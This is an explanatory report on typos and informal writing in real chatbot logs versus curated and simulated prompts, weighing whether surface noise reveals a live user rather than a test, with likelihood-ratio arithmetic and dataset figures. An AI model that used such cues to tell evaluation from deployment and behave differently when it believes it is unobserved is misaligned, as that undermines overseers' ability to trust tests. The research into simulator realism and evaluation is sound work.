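# Typos and informal writing in real chatbot prompts compared with curated instruction data

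## Where chatbot prompts come from and what counts as surface noise

A prompt is the message someone sends to a chatbot. People who write prompts for their own purposes misspell words, skip capitals and punctuation, and use fragments, much as they do in text messages. The prompts developers use to teach a chatbot to follow instructions are usually tidier, because hired writers compose them or another language model generates them. Surface noise means misspellings, missing punctuation and capitals, slang and broken grammar, regardless of what the prompt asks for. It overlaps with register, the level of formality, but a prompt can be informal without errors, as in "Hey, what's a good name for a cat?"

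If typos appear mostly in messages from real people, a model could in principle treat a typo as a sign that it is talking to a real person. How reliable this sign is depends partly on how the prompts were produced and how their errors are counted.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. A set written or generated for this purpose is called curated instruction data. Developers and outside evaluators then test the model by sending it prompts. Deployment is the use of the released model by its actual users. Developers can also train models on text from deployment. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 45,000 conversations from their own chatbot site, and an earlier model, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on chats that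 ChatGPT users had shared. A model's training data may therefore well include users' typos before the model is released.

### Four ways a prompt comes about

Logged prompts are messages that people typed to a working chatbot and that its operator recorded. Phone autocorrect or a browser's spellchecker removes some typing errors before the message is sent and occasionally adds one by swapping in the wrong word. Users have little reason to proofread, since the chatbot will probably understand them anyway. Operators make small changes before publication, masking names and addresses, dropping some conversations and sometimes filtering out abuse. Zheng and colleagues describe their release as raw text without processing, but Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found placeholders for people's names in 28.2% of its conversations. A spellchecker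 would flag these placeholders as misspellings.

Contractor-written prompts come from people hired or assigned to write them. These writers make typos too, but guidelines discourage sloppy text and reviewers can reject or fix it. How many errors this removes depends on the task. For the HH-RLHF dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of its answers, which leaves less room for polishing than writing an exemplary question does. Zheng and colleagues list 338,704 conversations in it from only 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each, so the typing habits of a few dozen heavy contributors could determine the error rate of the whole dataset.

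A language model writes synthetic prompts by choosing one likely word piece after another. A misspelled word is rarely the likely continuation of a well-spelled sentence, so errors tend not to appear even before anyone reviews the output, unless the model is told to include them or imitates examples that contain them. Developers may then filter the output for duplicates and malformed items.

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user's side of a whole conversation. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning with unreliable dialogue data, describes UltraChat, an early dataset made this way, with 1.5 million conversations in which ChatGPT imitates the human. More recent simulators learn from logs. Suh and Chang label each logged conversation with the user's goal, then train a model to write the next user message or end the conversation, given that goal and the conversation so far.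 Such a simulator can learn noise from its training data, but rules on its output can remove it. When Suh and Chang used their simulators to test assistants, they required each user message to contain between 3 and 25 words and did not allow it to copy the problem statement.

### The published collections

Five collections recur in comparisons of real and curated prompts. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes for four of them. The figures for the fifth, WildChat, come from *ReSURE*, which gives no token count. Tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads, and an English word averages somewhat more than one token.

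| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | When | Conversations | Mean turns | Mean tokens per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model, prompted by Stanford researchers | 2023 | 52,002 | 1.00 | 19.67 |
| Dolly | Employees of the software company Databricks | 2023 | 15,011 | 1.00 | 110.25 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | to April 2023 | 46,283 | 2.34 | 33.41 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free chatbot site | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 69.83 |
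| WildChat | Users of free ChatGPT access | 2023–24 | 1.04 million | 2.54 | – |

OpenAssistant fits the contractor category only loosely, since its roughly 13,500 contributors were neither hired nor assigned. Many Dolly tasks include a reference passage, mostly from Wikipedia, for the model to summarise or search, and these passages probably account for most of the length of Dolly's long prompts. An error rate computed over a whole Dolly prompt therefore reflects Wikipedia's edited prose more than the writing of the employee who wrote the question.

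LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat were collected in different ways. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where anyone could talk to 25 models without paying or registering, and could also compare two anonymous models side by side and vote. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) therefore treats the log's 777,453 English conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. The log may not represent ordinary use, since a real visitor might type a riddle only to see which model fails, without needing the answer. WildChat's operators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to record conversations. Its 204,736 users wrote in 68 languages.

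Both first releases contain conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024, which are long out of date. People may type differently to a chatbot they expect to handle any input. Two later collections include conversations from 2025.

WildChat-4.8M extends the older log to July 31, 2025. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public version holds 3.20 million conversations, 90% of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations, make up 39% of the collection. The most common template, a block of rules for a playful bot in a gaming group, occurs 200,698 times, so a single typo in it would be counted that many times if duplicates were kept. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* screened out repeated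 seven-word sequences, which cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat users resembled the most active Copilot users more than the occasional ones in their goals and subjects, with more programming and creative writing and less shopping and travel. The most active Copilot users also wrote longer sentences than the occasional ones. If active users also spell better, which nobody has shown, WildChat understates the noise in an average person's prompts.

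ShareChat holds 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. Yan and colleagues collected them by searching the Internet Archive for the web addresses created when users make chats public. They argue that because people decided to share only after the conversation was over, knowing they were being recorded could not change how they wrote, as it might for someone who accepts WildChat's terms beforehand. That argument is sound, but the method introduces another bias because people choose which chats to show others. Suh and Chang point out that this may favour particular users and conversations. For example, people embarrassed by their spelling might not share their chats.

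### Five types of noise, and one prompt that has them all

Sperduti and Moreo (2025) report in their survey, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, that linguists have no agreed definition of a misspelling. Some schemes sort misspellings into three kinds and others into fourteen. Part of the difficulty is that any definition needs a standard, and English has several. For example, "labor" is correct in American English but a misspelling in British English. Some sociolinguists reject the word "misspelling" and speak of spelling variation instead, arguing that writers often depart from the norm on purpose to show where they come from or which group they belong to.

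Five working definitions are enough to compare prompts. A misspelling is a spelling that no standard variety of the language accepts for the word the writer meant, so "loose" for "lose" counts. Missing punctuation means the absence of full stops, question marks, commas or apostrophes that edited prose would have. Missing capitals are lowercase letters at the start of a sentence, in a name or in the pronoun "I". Slang includes chat abbreviations and words used mainly in casual talk. Broken grammar means a construction that fluent speakers would not accept in edited writing, such as a verb that disagrees with its subject.

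Here is an invented prompt:

> can u check my cover letter its for a job at teh libary, i never wrote one before and they wants it by friday lol

Sperduti and Moreo cite a distinction from the study of language learners between a mistake, which comes from tiredness or carelessness, and an error, which comes from not knowing. "Teh" is a mistake, because the writer typed two letters in the wrong order and would fix it on sight. "Libary" is harder to judge, because a person who pronounces the word without its first "r" may spell it that way every time.

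The missing capitals are more likely a habit or a choice than a run of slips, because the whole message is in lowercase. Many phones automatically capitalise the first word of a message and the pronoun "I", so an all-lowercase message suggests that the writer either used a computer keyboard or turned the feature off because they like the look. In some circles, capital letters and full stops come across as stiff or cross. The missing full stop at the end is also more likely a habit or a choice, and "u" and "lol" are choices. The apostrophe missing from "its" could be due to haste, indifference or ignorance, and there is no way to tell which from the prompt.

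"They wants" breaks a rule of standard English, perhaps because the writer changed "he" to "they" and left the verb alone, or because English is their second language. "I never wrote one before" is less clearly an error. Many Americans would say it, but a British editor would probably change it to "I have never written one".

Counting all of this as errors therefore mixes at least two things: how carefully somebody typed and what style they prefer. Hired writers working under guidelines have reason to avoid both typos and informal style. A language model told to imitate a casual user can easily drop capitals and write "u", but producing a believable typo such as "libary" requires some idea of which mistakes people really make. Sperduti and Moreo separate natural misspellings, found in real text, from synthetic ones that a program inserts, for example by swapping neighbouring letters. They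 also warn that the line is blurred, because any synthetic misspelling could occur naturally.

### How to count errors, and how the counts go wrong

A dictionary spellchecker flags any word that isn't on its list. In the prompt above, it would catch "teh" and "libary" and might flag "u" and "lol", depending on the list. It would miss "its" and "wants", which are real words used incorrectly, and it ignores punctuation. The method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses real errors and wrongly flags names, technical terms and foreign words.

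*PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) measured how many of a spellchecker's flags were false alarms. The researchers collected more than 61,000 different prompts from open-source Python programs. Programmers had written these prompts into their software, so they differ from chat messages. The spellchecker cspell raised close to 28,000 flags on the English prompts, many of them for proper nouns or programming terms. Removing capitalised words and words containing an underscore left 16,989 flags. Two of the researchers independently checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33% to 40% to be true errors. From this, the team estimated that about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

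The estimate is reasonable as rough arithmetic. A third to two-fifths of 16,989 is between 5,600 and 6,800 errors, spread over about 49,000 English prompts. But it assumes that every error is in a different prompt. If the typos cluster, as they would when some programmers check their spelling and others never do, fewer prompts contain one. On the other hand, the method missed wrong words that exist in the dictionary and misspelled words that the filter removed because they began with a capital, so the true number of errors is higher. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the original flags are errors, so the unfiltered count would have overstated the noise by a factor of four or five. Even by the corrected figure, text written with some care for repeated use still has typos.

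A spellchecker's false alarms distort the comparison most when they are more common in one dataset than the other. Suppose a log is full of programming questions and character names from fan fiction, while the curated set contains questions about photosynthesis. The spellchecker will flag far more words in the log even if everyone typed equally well.

Rule-based grammar checkers like LanguageTool go further by matching text against hand-written patterns, such as "they" followed by a verb ending in "-s", a sentence that starts in lowercase, or "i" standing alone. Such a checker would find "they wants" and most of the missing capitals in the invented prompt, but it would probably miss the run-on sentence. Its rules assume edited prose, so it can flag lists, headings, lines of code, and dialect forms that are correct for the person using them. One error can also hide another, because many rules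 rely on a guess about each word's part of speech, and a misspelling can make that guess wrong.

One of the two main ways to score typos with a language model is to ask it to list or correct the errors, then count the changes. The model can use context, so it should catch a misused "its" and recognise a character's name as a name. It may also overcorrect, for example by rewriting "i never wrote one before" in a way that counts as several edits and repairs nothing. The results can change with the wording of the instruction and the version of the model, which makes them hard to reproduce. It is essential to check the model's scores against human judgments, but people may also disagree with each other. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini label whether users' tasks had been completed, which is a different job from finding typos, and compared its labels with those of two human annotators. On a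 scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.29 with one annotator and 0.12 with the other. The two humans scored only 0.25 with each other, largely because they differed over how to label conversations that had no real task, such as a bare "Hi". Annotators could disagree in a similar way about whether a lowercase letter is a mistake.

The other form measures perplexity instead of listing errors. Perplexity rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict, so typos raise it, but so do rare subjects and unusual requests. Suh and Chang trained a separate user simulator on each of seven collections and tested it on held-out messages from the same collection. Perplexity was 4.53 for the crowdworkers' messages in HH-RLHF and 7.33 for ShareChat. They warn that such a difference may reflect how predictable each collection is, and suggest that formulaic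 prompts from crowdworkers may explain the low figure. A low score can also hide typos, because a simulator can learn to predict a typo that is repeated often in its training data.

### What a fair comparison needs

The prompts and the curated data have to be in the same language and, where possible, the same variety of it. An English sample from a worldwide log includes many people writing in their second or third language, more than a set written by the staff of an American company does.

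The comparison should use only the first message of each conversation. Alpaca and Dolly contain only single-turn prompts, and later messages in chat logs are often fragments such as "shorter" or "no the other one", which depend on earlier messages and would look like broken grammar in isolation.

Researchers have to remove code and pasted text before measuring surface noise, since the user did not type them for the prompt. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) identified 587,568 conversations in WildChat's 3.2-million release, or 18.4%, as related to code. It found them by looking for code in the chatbot's replies, so the user's own message may contain none, and a researcher has to check each message separately. Pasted prose is harder to detect than code. A student's essay or a prompt copied from a website contains the errors of whoever wrote it.

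The rest of the cleaning can follow Suh and Chang, who kept English conversations, removed duplicates within and between collections, dropped boilerplate prompts, deleted the privacy placeholders and drew 50,000 conversations from each source. Some differences between sources remain that filtering cannot remove. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses WildChat-4.8M beside ShareChat, cautions that contrasts between the two combine differences in how the data were gathered, where the users live and which model they were talking to. This caution applies even more to comparisons between a chat log and an instruction set, where the tasks also differ.

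Finally, prompts differ so much in length that studies need to report error rates both per prompt and per word. With only one of the two, readers can't tell whether a difference reflects typing or length. Suppose two groups both make one mistake per hundred words, scattered at random. If the first group's prompts are 15 words long, about the average for Alpaca, 14% of them will contain a mistake. If the second group's prompts are 50 words long, closer to LMSYS-Chat-1M, 39% will. The second group's rate per prompt is nearly three times as high, although both groups type equally accurately. A rate per word corrects for this, but it is misleading for missing opening capitals and final full stops, because a one-sentence prompt can lack each only once, however long it is.

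## Three views on whether a typo reveals a real user

A misspelling such as "libary" is evidence that a prompt came from a real user only if real users make such errors more often than the hired writers of curated prompts do. Forensic scientists face the same problem when they compare an anonymous message with a suspect's writing. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival explanation. For typos, that means the share of real users' prompts that contain an error divided by the share of curated prompts that do. A ratio of 1 favours neither source.

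In court, the expert reports only the ratio. The judge or jury then combine it with what they already believed, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a 50% probability gives odds of 1 and an 80% probability gives odds of 4.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of real prompts and 3% of curated ones contain an error, and that a prompt is equally likely to come from either source. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an error raises the odds of a real user from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. A clean prompt has a likelihood ratio of about 0.72 (70% divided by 97%), so it lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%.

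### Nobody pays for typos

One view is that typos are good evidence of a real user, because contractors earn nothing extra for adding them and language models rarely produce them, whereas a user in a hurry loses nothing by leaving one in. If that is right, curated data contains almost no typos, so they can be many times more common in real prompts even if most users spell well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that typos appear in 5% of real prompts and 0.1% of curated ones. They would then be 50 times as common in real prompts, and if a prompt were equally likely to come from either source, a single typo would raise the probability of a real user to 98%.

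This argument is reconstructed from how people produce curated data, but some researchers have written its conclusion into their instructions. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to imitate customers in service chats with merchants. They showed annotators a real conversation beside a simulated one and asked which was human. Their annotation guide lists typing errors, filler words, abbreviations and slang as signs of a human, and perfect grammar and punctuation as signs of an AI. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, implicitly make the same assumption when they ask language models whether a conversation arose naturally, for example through "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone".

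There is also evidence that models write cleanly by default. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, used a language model to play the user. In early versions, the model wrote several grammatically correct paragraphs at a time, which the developers judged unlike real chats. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) also found fewer errors in most simulated users' messages than in real ones.

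Chen and colleagues' annotators flagged a lack of human imperfection in 94% to 99% of samples from three models that had no training on the customer chats. The guide had told the annotators to look for this, so the result shows that the models' output was too clean by the guide's standard, but not how much weight people would give to spelling without that instruction.

In *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), crowdworkers tried to tell which of two conversations with film recommendation bots had a human user, and explained their choices in their own words. One reasoned that a bot was unlikely to misspell *Anna Karenina*. But the simulated user's designers had deliberately put typos into a few of its stock sentences, so the misspelling was not reliable evidence of a human, even if a human had typed it.

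However, grammar, spelling and punctuation together account for only 39 of the 547 labels that the researchers gave to the workers' comments, or about 7%. Far more comments concerned how human the conversation sounded overall, or whether the user seemed to understand the bot. The labels record what the workers mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them, but they fit a more sceptical view of typos.

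### Most prompts carry no such sign

Someone who accepts the likelihood ratio of 10 can still consider typos a weak sign, because they help only when present, and 70% of real prompts in the invented example have no error. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of how researchers identify writers by their style, reports the same weakness in work on individual misspellings, because a person can write a short document without making any of their usual errors. Many prompts are much shorter than a document.

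AUROC measures how well typos separate real prompts from curated ones overall. Suppose we pick one prompt of each kind at random and guess that the one with an error is real, tossing a coin if both or neither have one. The AUROC is the share of guesses that are correct in the long run, where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The invented rates give about 0.64, because in 68% of pairs neither prompt contains an error and we have to toss a coin. A typo can therefore be strong evidence when it occurs, even though typos do little to sort prompts in general. Some of the disagreement about whether typos are "reliable" may arise because some people mean the strength of that evidence and others mean how well typos sort prompts overall.

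The share of prompts that come from real users also matters. If it is only 5%, an error with the same ratio of 10 raises the probability that a prompt is real to just 34%, because curated prompts are so numerous that those with errors outnumber real prompts with errors by nearly two to one. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives a medical example with a similar ratio. A positive result on a common blood test is about 10.3 times as likely in a man with prostate cancer as in a man without it. That result means a 97% chance of cancer for an 80-year-old whose chance was 80% before the test, but less than 5% for a 25-year-old whose chance was 0.5%.

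A prompt's content does much to set those starting odds. A physics question with four lettered answers looks like an exam item. A student could have pasted it in, but a reader might put the chance of a real user at 5% before considering the spelling. A message that begins "my landlord just emailed me this" and includes the email starts from much higher odds, so a typo adds little evidence. On this view, spelling slightly adjusts a judgment based mainly on what the prompt asks for, its layout and what came before it.

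Research on user simulators supports part of this. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers hid the last user message in 1,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 write the most likely replacement. A judge model rated the real messages as more user-like on every dimension, with the widest gap in information pacing, roughly how much a user discloses at a time. In an example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a simulated customer opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one typically asks for help with a return and gives a first name. Chen and colleagues' annotators also flagged 78% to 87% of the untrained models' samples for giving too much information at once, and 81% to 86% for being too cooperative. These differences would remain even if the real customers'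 spelling were corrected.

None of these researchers concludes that typos are a weak sign of a real user. They studied how simulators fail by comparing them with real users, and simulators are only one source of curated prompts. Human contractors are another, and they may well disclose information at the same pace as real users. Some of the cues that distinguish simulators from real users would therefore be less useful for identifying contractor-written prompts, and the argument has to rely more on content and format.

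Typos also come from people who aren't chatting, such as the programmers whose prompts Pister and colleagues checked. A program may send such a prompt thousands of times, with the same typo, without anyone typing it again. The researchers also found typos in their own prompts and in academic papers they had reviewed. Someone who writes a test by hand can make typos too.

### A sign that others can copy

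Typos may also be weaker evidence of a real user than they used to be. This could happen without any change in users, if curated prompts come to contain more errors. For example, if the share of curated prompts with an error rises from 3% to 15% while the share of real prompts with one stays at 30%, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2. If a prompt is equally likely to be real or curated before we check for errors, finding one then makes the probability that it is real 67%, down from 91%.

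Typos can become more common in curated data when developers imitate real users' errors. The stock sentences with typos from 2020 were an early, crude example. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* instructs one simulated user to transpose, omit or double letters in roughly one word out of five, and forbids it to correct itself. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that checks whether a simulated user's punctuation, capitals, typos and slang resemble those of a particular real user. Developers who choose simulators by such a score will tend to pick the ones with convincing errors.

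Training a simulator on real conversations may make it more realistic than giving it instructions does. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on real customer chats, annotators flagged a lack of human imperfection in 12% of its samples, and in 3% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Annotators who compared the final model's conversations with real ones did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is a strong result for customer-service chats with one company's merchants, but weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot for code or a poem. The researchers leave open-ended conversation to future work.

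A simulator can also add too many typos. At one typo in every five words, a 50-word prompt would contain ten. If few real users type that badly, so many errors would be evidence that the prompt came from the simulator, with a likelihood ratio below 1. A careful observer would therefore have to consider the number and kind of errors, not just whether there are any.

Real prompts can also be reused. Developers already fine-tune models on logged prompts, and evaluators can replay a recorded conversation, removing the chatbot's last answer and having a new model write another. The typos in such a prompt are genuine and still evidence that a real user wrote it, but they are no longer good evidence of a live user, meaning someone who has just sent the prompt and will use the answer.

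The idea that typos are losing their value as a sign of a real user is inferred from these practices. People who build simulators mostly want more realistic tests and more useful training data, and the effect on that sign is a side effect. It is also uneven, because old instruction sets stay as clean as they were. How fast the ratio falls depends on how much of a model's training and testing uses the newer material, which developers seldom disclose in detail.

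### Why several typos by one writer count for less

A misspelling and a lack of capitals in the same prompt seem to be two pieces of evidence for a real user. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each occurs in 30% of real prompts and 3% of curated ones. If they were independent, both would appear in 9% of real prompts and 0.09% of curated ones. The combined likelihood ratio would be 100, and with even prior odds the probability of a real user would be 99%.

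But a person who doesn't bother with capitals probably doesn't proofread either. Suppose that in both sources, half of the prompts with a misspelling also lack capitals. Then 15% of real prompts and 1.5% of curated ones have both. The ratio is still 10 and the probability is still 91%, so the missing capitals add no evidence that a real user wrote the prompt.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each source. *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction*, a paper on diagnosing children's diarrhoea, states this condition for medical tests. Among patients with the same kind of illness, one result must not help to predict another. For prompts, that would mean that among real users, knowing that someone misspelled one word doesn't help to predict whether they misspelled the next.

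Research on typing makes that hard to believe. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers, found large differences between individuals, and faster typists generally made fewer errors. Aalto University's *the traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes* describes some of the same volunteers as careless typists and others as attentive and error-free. The careless ones corrected many of their mistakes, so not every typo would remain in the prompts they send. Different kinds of error may also occur together. For *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), researchers built artificial error profiles on the assumption that lazy users combine informal wording with misspellings, and that people writing in a second language combine misspellings with wrong words or phrases. The assumption is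 plausible, but they did not measure it.

A second error can still add evidence. A contractor's typo that slipped past a reviewer is likely to be the only one in the prompt, while a user who never rereads may leave several. If half of the real prompts with a misspelling also lacked capitals but only a tenth of the curated ones did, the combined ratio would be 50. Measuring how much a second error adds requires counting how often errors occur together in each source. Ghatpande and colleagues recommend logistic regression, a statistical method that uses examples to estimate how much weight each piece of evidence should get alongside the others. *Honey authenticity*, which deals with laboratory tests for adulterated honey, takes the more cautious approach of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings.

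### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about how much messier logged prompts are than curated ones, since that gap sets the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a typo suggests a real user. Whether the ratio will last depends on whether simulated users can reproduce the messiness. Logged prompts can also be replayed, which raises the question of whether a user-written prompt means that a user is present. Finally, a typo could be excellent evidence without affecting any model's guesses, so it also matters which cues language models use to guess whether a user is real.

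## How much messier logged prompts are than curated ones

No published table appears to compare error rates in logged and curated prompts, counted the same way, for any of the five types of noise. Researchers have measured a few rates among real users, mostly in small or unusual groups. The most detailed comparison of real and synthetic text uses search logs from a Danish encyclopedia and covers sentence form rather than spelling.

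Even less is known about curated prompts. There seem to be no published noise rates for Dolly, for No Robots (prompts and answers that the company Hugging Face commissioned from human writers), or for the prompts that hired labelers wrote for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The same seems true of Alpaca, UltraChat, and prompts that a language model writes while playing an invented person.

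*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares its log with Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared. It covers length, language and the share of offensive messages, but does not count writing errors.

The WildChat paper measured how well each collection covers the others by fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 2 on each one and testing how well it predicted the opening prompts of the rest. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any other copy except the one trained on the collection being predicted, and it came close to the best scores on Alpaca and Dolly. The scores reflect subject, length and spelling together, so they don't show how common errors are. But they are consistent with logs containing many prompts that would fit in a curated set.

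### A few short prompts

The WildChat prompt "What version are you" has no question mark, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompt "do you know llama.cpp?" doesn't start with a capital letter. Neither contains a spelling mistake, although a dictionary spellchecker would probably flag "llama.cpp", the name of a program for running language models on ordinary computers.

The first prompt in Alpaca, "Give three tips for staying healthy.", starts with a capital letter and ends with a full stop. Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote, is less uniform. One of its prompts, "Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope", has no final punctuation.

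*WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot of the same name, sorts typed messages into eight kinds and gives one example of each in the user's own spelling, including "fancy words for exercise?", "zodiac sign" and "how long after gall stone surgery I can travel?". Six of the eight start with a lowercase letter, and one of the other two starts with the pronoun "I". None has a clear misspelling, though "gallstone" is usually one word. All six questions end in a question mark. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate what people asked for, and eight is far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that missing capitals may be much more common than misspellings. If so, a study that counts only misspellings would miss most of the noise.

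### The evidence for each type of noise

*WaLLM* also has the most direct count of misspellings by real users. Users of its chatbot could tap ready-made questions or type their own, and 9% of the typed queries contained a spelling error. That figure comes from a sample of 360 queries, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way.

A bigger problem is that eight of the chatbot's 96 users wrote 4,722 of the 5,671 typed queries, or 83%. Unless the sample gave these eight less weight, the 9% mostly reflects their spelling.

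The queries were also short, averaging seven words in the eight examples. If that length is typical, misspellings in 9% of queries work out to a little more than one per hundred words. At that rate, about half of all 50-word prompts would contain a misspelling, so the 9% figure does not apply to a log with longer messages.

The evidence on curated prompts is only indirect. The closest figure comes from Pister and colleagues, who estimate that one in eight prompts in programmers' software contains a typo, which is no lower than the rate on WhatsApp. The two rates were counted differently, and the programmers' prompts are probably longer, but the comparison still gives a reason to doubt that human-written curated prompts are almost free of typos. Prompts written by language models may come closer to zero, but this is inferred from how the models generate text, not from a published count for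 Alpaca or UltraChat.

*Missing punctuation.* The Danish study counted question marks, and the results appear below. Liu and colleagues also provide weak evidence of missing punctuation. They scored the user messages from 1,000 WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The real users' messages scored 11.36, higher than those of six of the seven simulated users in the study.

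People asking a chatbot for help with an email or a holiday probably don't write like a textbook for sixteen-year-olds. Missing full stops may partly explain the high score, because the readability formula adds 0.39 for each extra word in the average sentence. If someone leaves out the full stop between two ten-word sentences, the program may count one 20-word sentence and raise the score by 3.9 years. Pasted text and technical vocabulary would also raise it, so the score doesn't measure how many full stops are missing.

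No one seems to have published a rate of missing capitals for any of the logs or curated sets. A count would need to account for the many languages without capital letters, such as Chinese, which makes up 13% of WildChat's messages. Even in English, lowercase is weak evidence of how well a person can write. Grammar Girl, a well-known writer on English usage, admits in her newsletter *Good grammar matters in prompts ... kind of* that she doesn't always capitalise the first word of her own prompts or end them with a full stop.

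*Slang.* There seem to be no counts of slang either. Zhao and colleagues compare offensive language across datasets, but their figures reflect what people ask for more than how they write. Nearly nine in ten of the offensive messages in WildChat were sexual, and a sexual request can be written in perfect English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, against 0.53% in OpenAssistant, 0.01% in Alpaca and 0.00% in Dolly. Flagged messages are thus about 600 times as common in WildChat as in Alpaca, and no study has measured a gap that wide for any type of surface noise. This lends some support to the view that content distinguishes real users' prompts from curated ones better than spelling does.

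Liu and colleagues also ran LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, over their 1,000 real conversations and found an error rate of 9.17, but their table gives no unit. Users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, spread over seven messages, so the rate works out to about two flagged errors per message if it is per hundred words, or about 1.3 if it is per conversation.

The figure covers more than grammar, because LanguageTool also flags misspellings, missing apostrophes and sentences that start in lowercase. Some flags will be false alarms. The researchers also chose conversations in which the user worked on one task for at least four turns, so most of the messages are follow-ups, where fragments are normal. They ran the same checker on simulated users, most of whom scored lower, but not on Dolly, Alpaca or any other curated set. The datasets are public and the checker is free,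 so anyone could run it on both logged and curated prompts.

### Real and synthetic queries to a Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared real and synthetic queries to the search assistant of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which searches about 240,000 articles for relevant passages and has a language model write an answer from them. They estimated how often the assistant needs a language model to expand or rewrite a query before searching. The estimate was more than 90% using synthetic queries, but 27.8% using real ones.

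They traced this to the way people phrase their queries. A typical real query only names a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy"). The researchers compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of 1,000. For the first set, GPT-5.2 read whole encyclopedia articles and wrote questions about them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, then produced the other two sets by rewriting each question as a string of keywords and as a natural question.

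| | Real queries | GPT-5.2's originals | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword-style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Contain a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

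One-word queries best distinguish the real data from the synthetic data. They are at least 44 times as common among the real queries as in any of the synthetic sets, so in this setting a one-word query is strong evidence of a real user. But 91.2% of real queries have more than one word, so most real queries can't be identified this way.

How strongly a missing question mark suggests that a query came from a real user depends almost entirely on which synthetic set is used for comparison. In the real set, 70.2% of queries have no question mark. Dividing that by the share in each synthetic set gives a likelihood ratio of 54 for the questions rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 5 for GPT-5.2's originals, and 0.8 for the keyword set. The last ratio is below 1 because 89.4% of the keyword queries have no question mark, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was instructed to avoid full sentences and questions.

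The figures for keyword style are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2's originals are labeled keyword-style about as often as real queries (39.7% versus 40.4%), even though they are three times as long and include elaborate instructions. One asks for a yes or no, with a brief justification, on whether impressionism differs fundamentally from earlier European painting. The categories must also overlap, because the well-formed and keyword-style shares add up to 105% for GPT-5.2's originals and 133% for the set rewritten as keywords. Unlike word counts and question marks, these labels seem too loose for precise comparison, so the 21.0% of real queries labeled well-formed should be taken as approximate.

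GPT-5.2's instructions also account for some of the gap. The researchers asked for queries that a reader could understand without any context, and they assigned each one a form, such as a comparison or a list. Both requirements make queries longer. But they also gave the model real queries as examples of style, and its median query was still 19 words long, compared with five or six for real users. The comparison used only one reasonable set of instructions, and the same model might have come closer with others.

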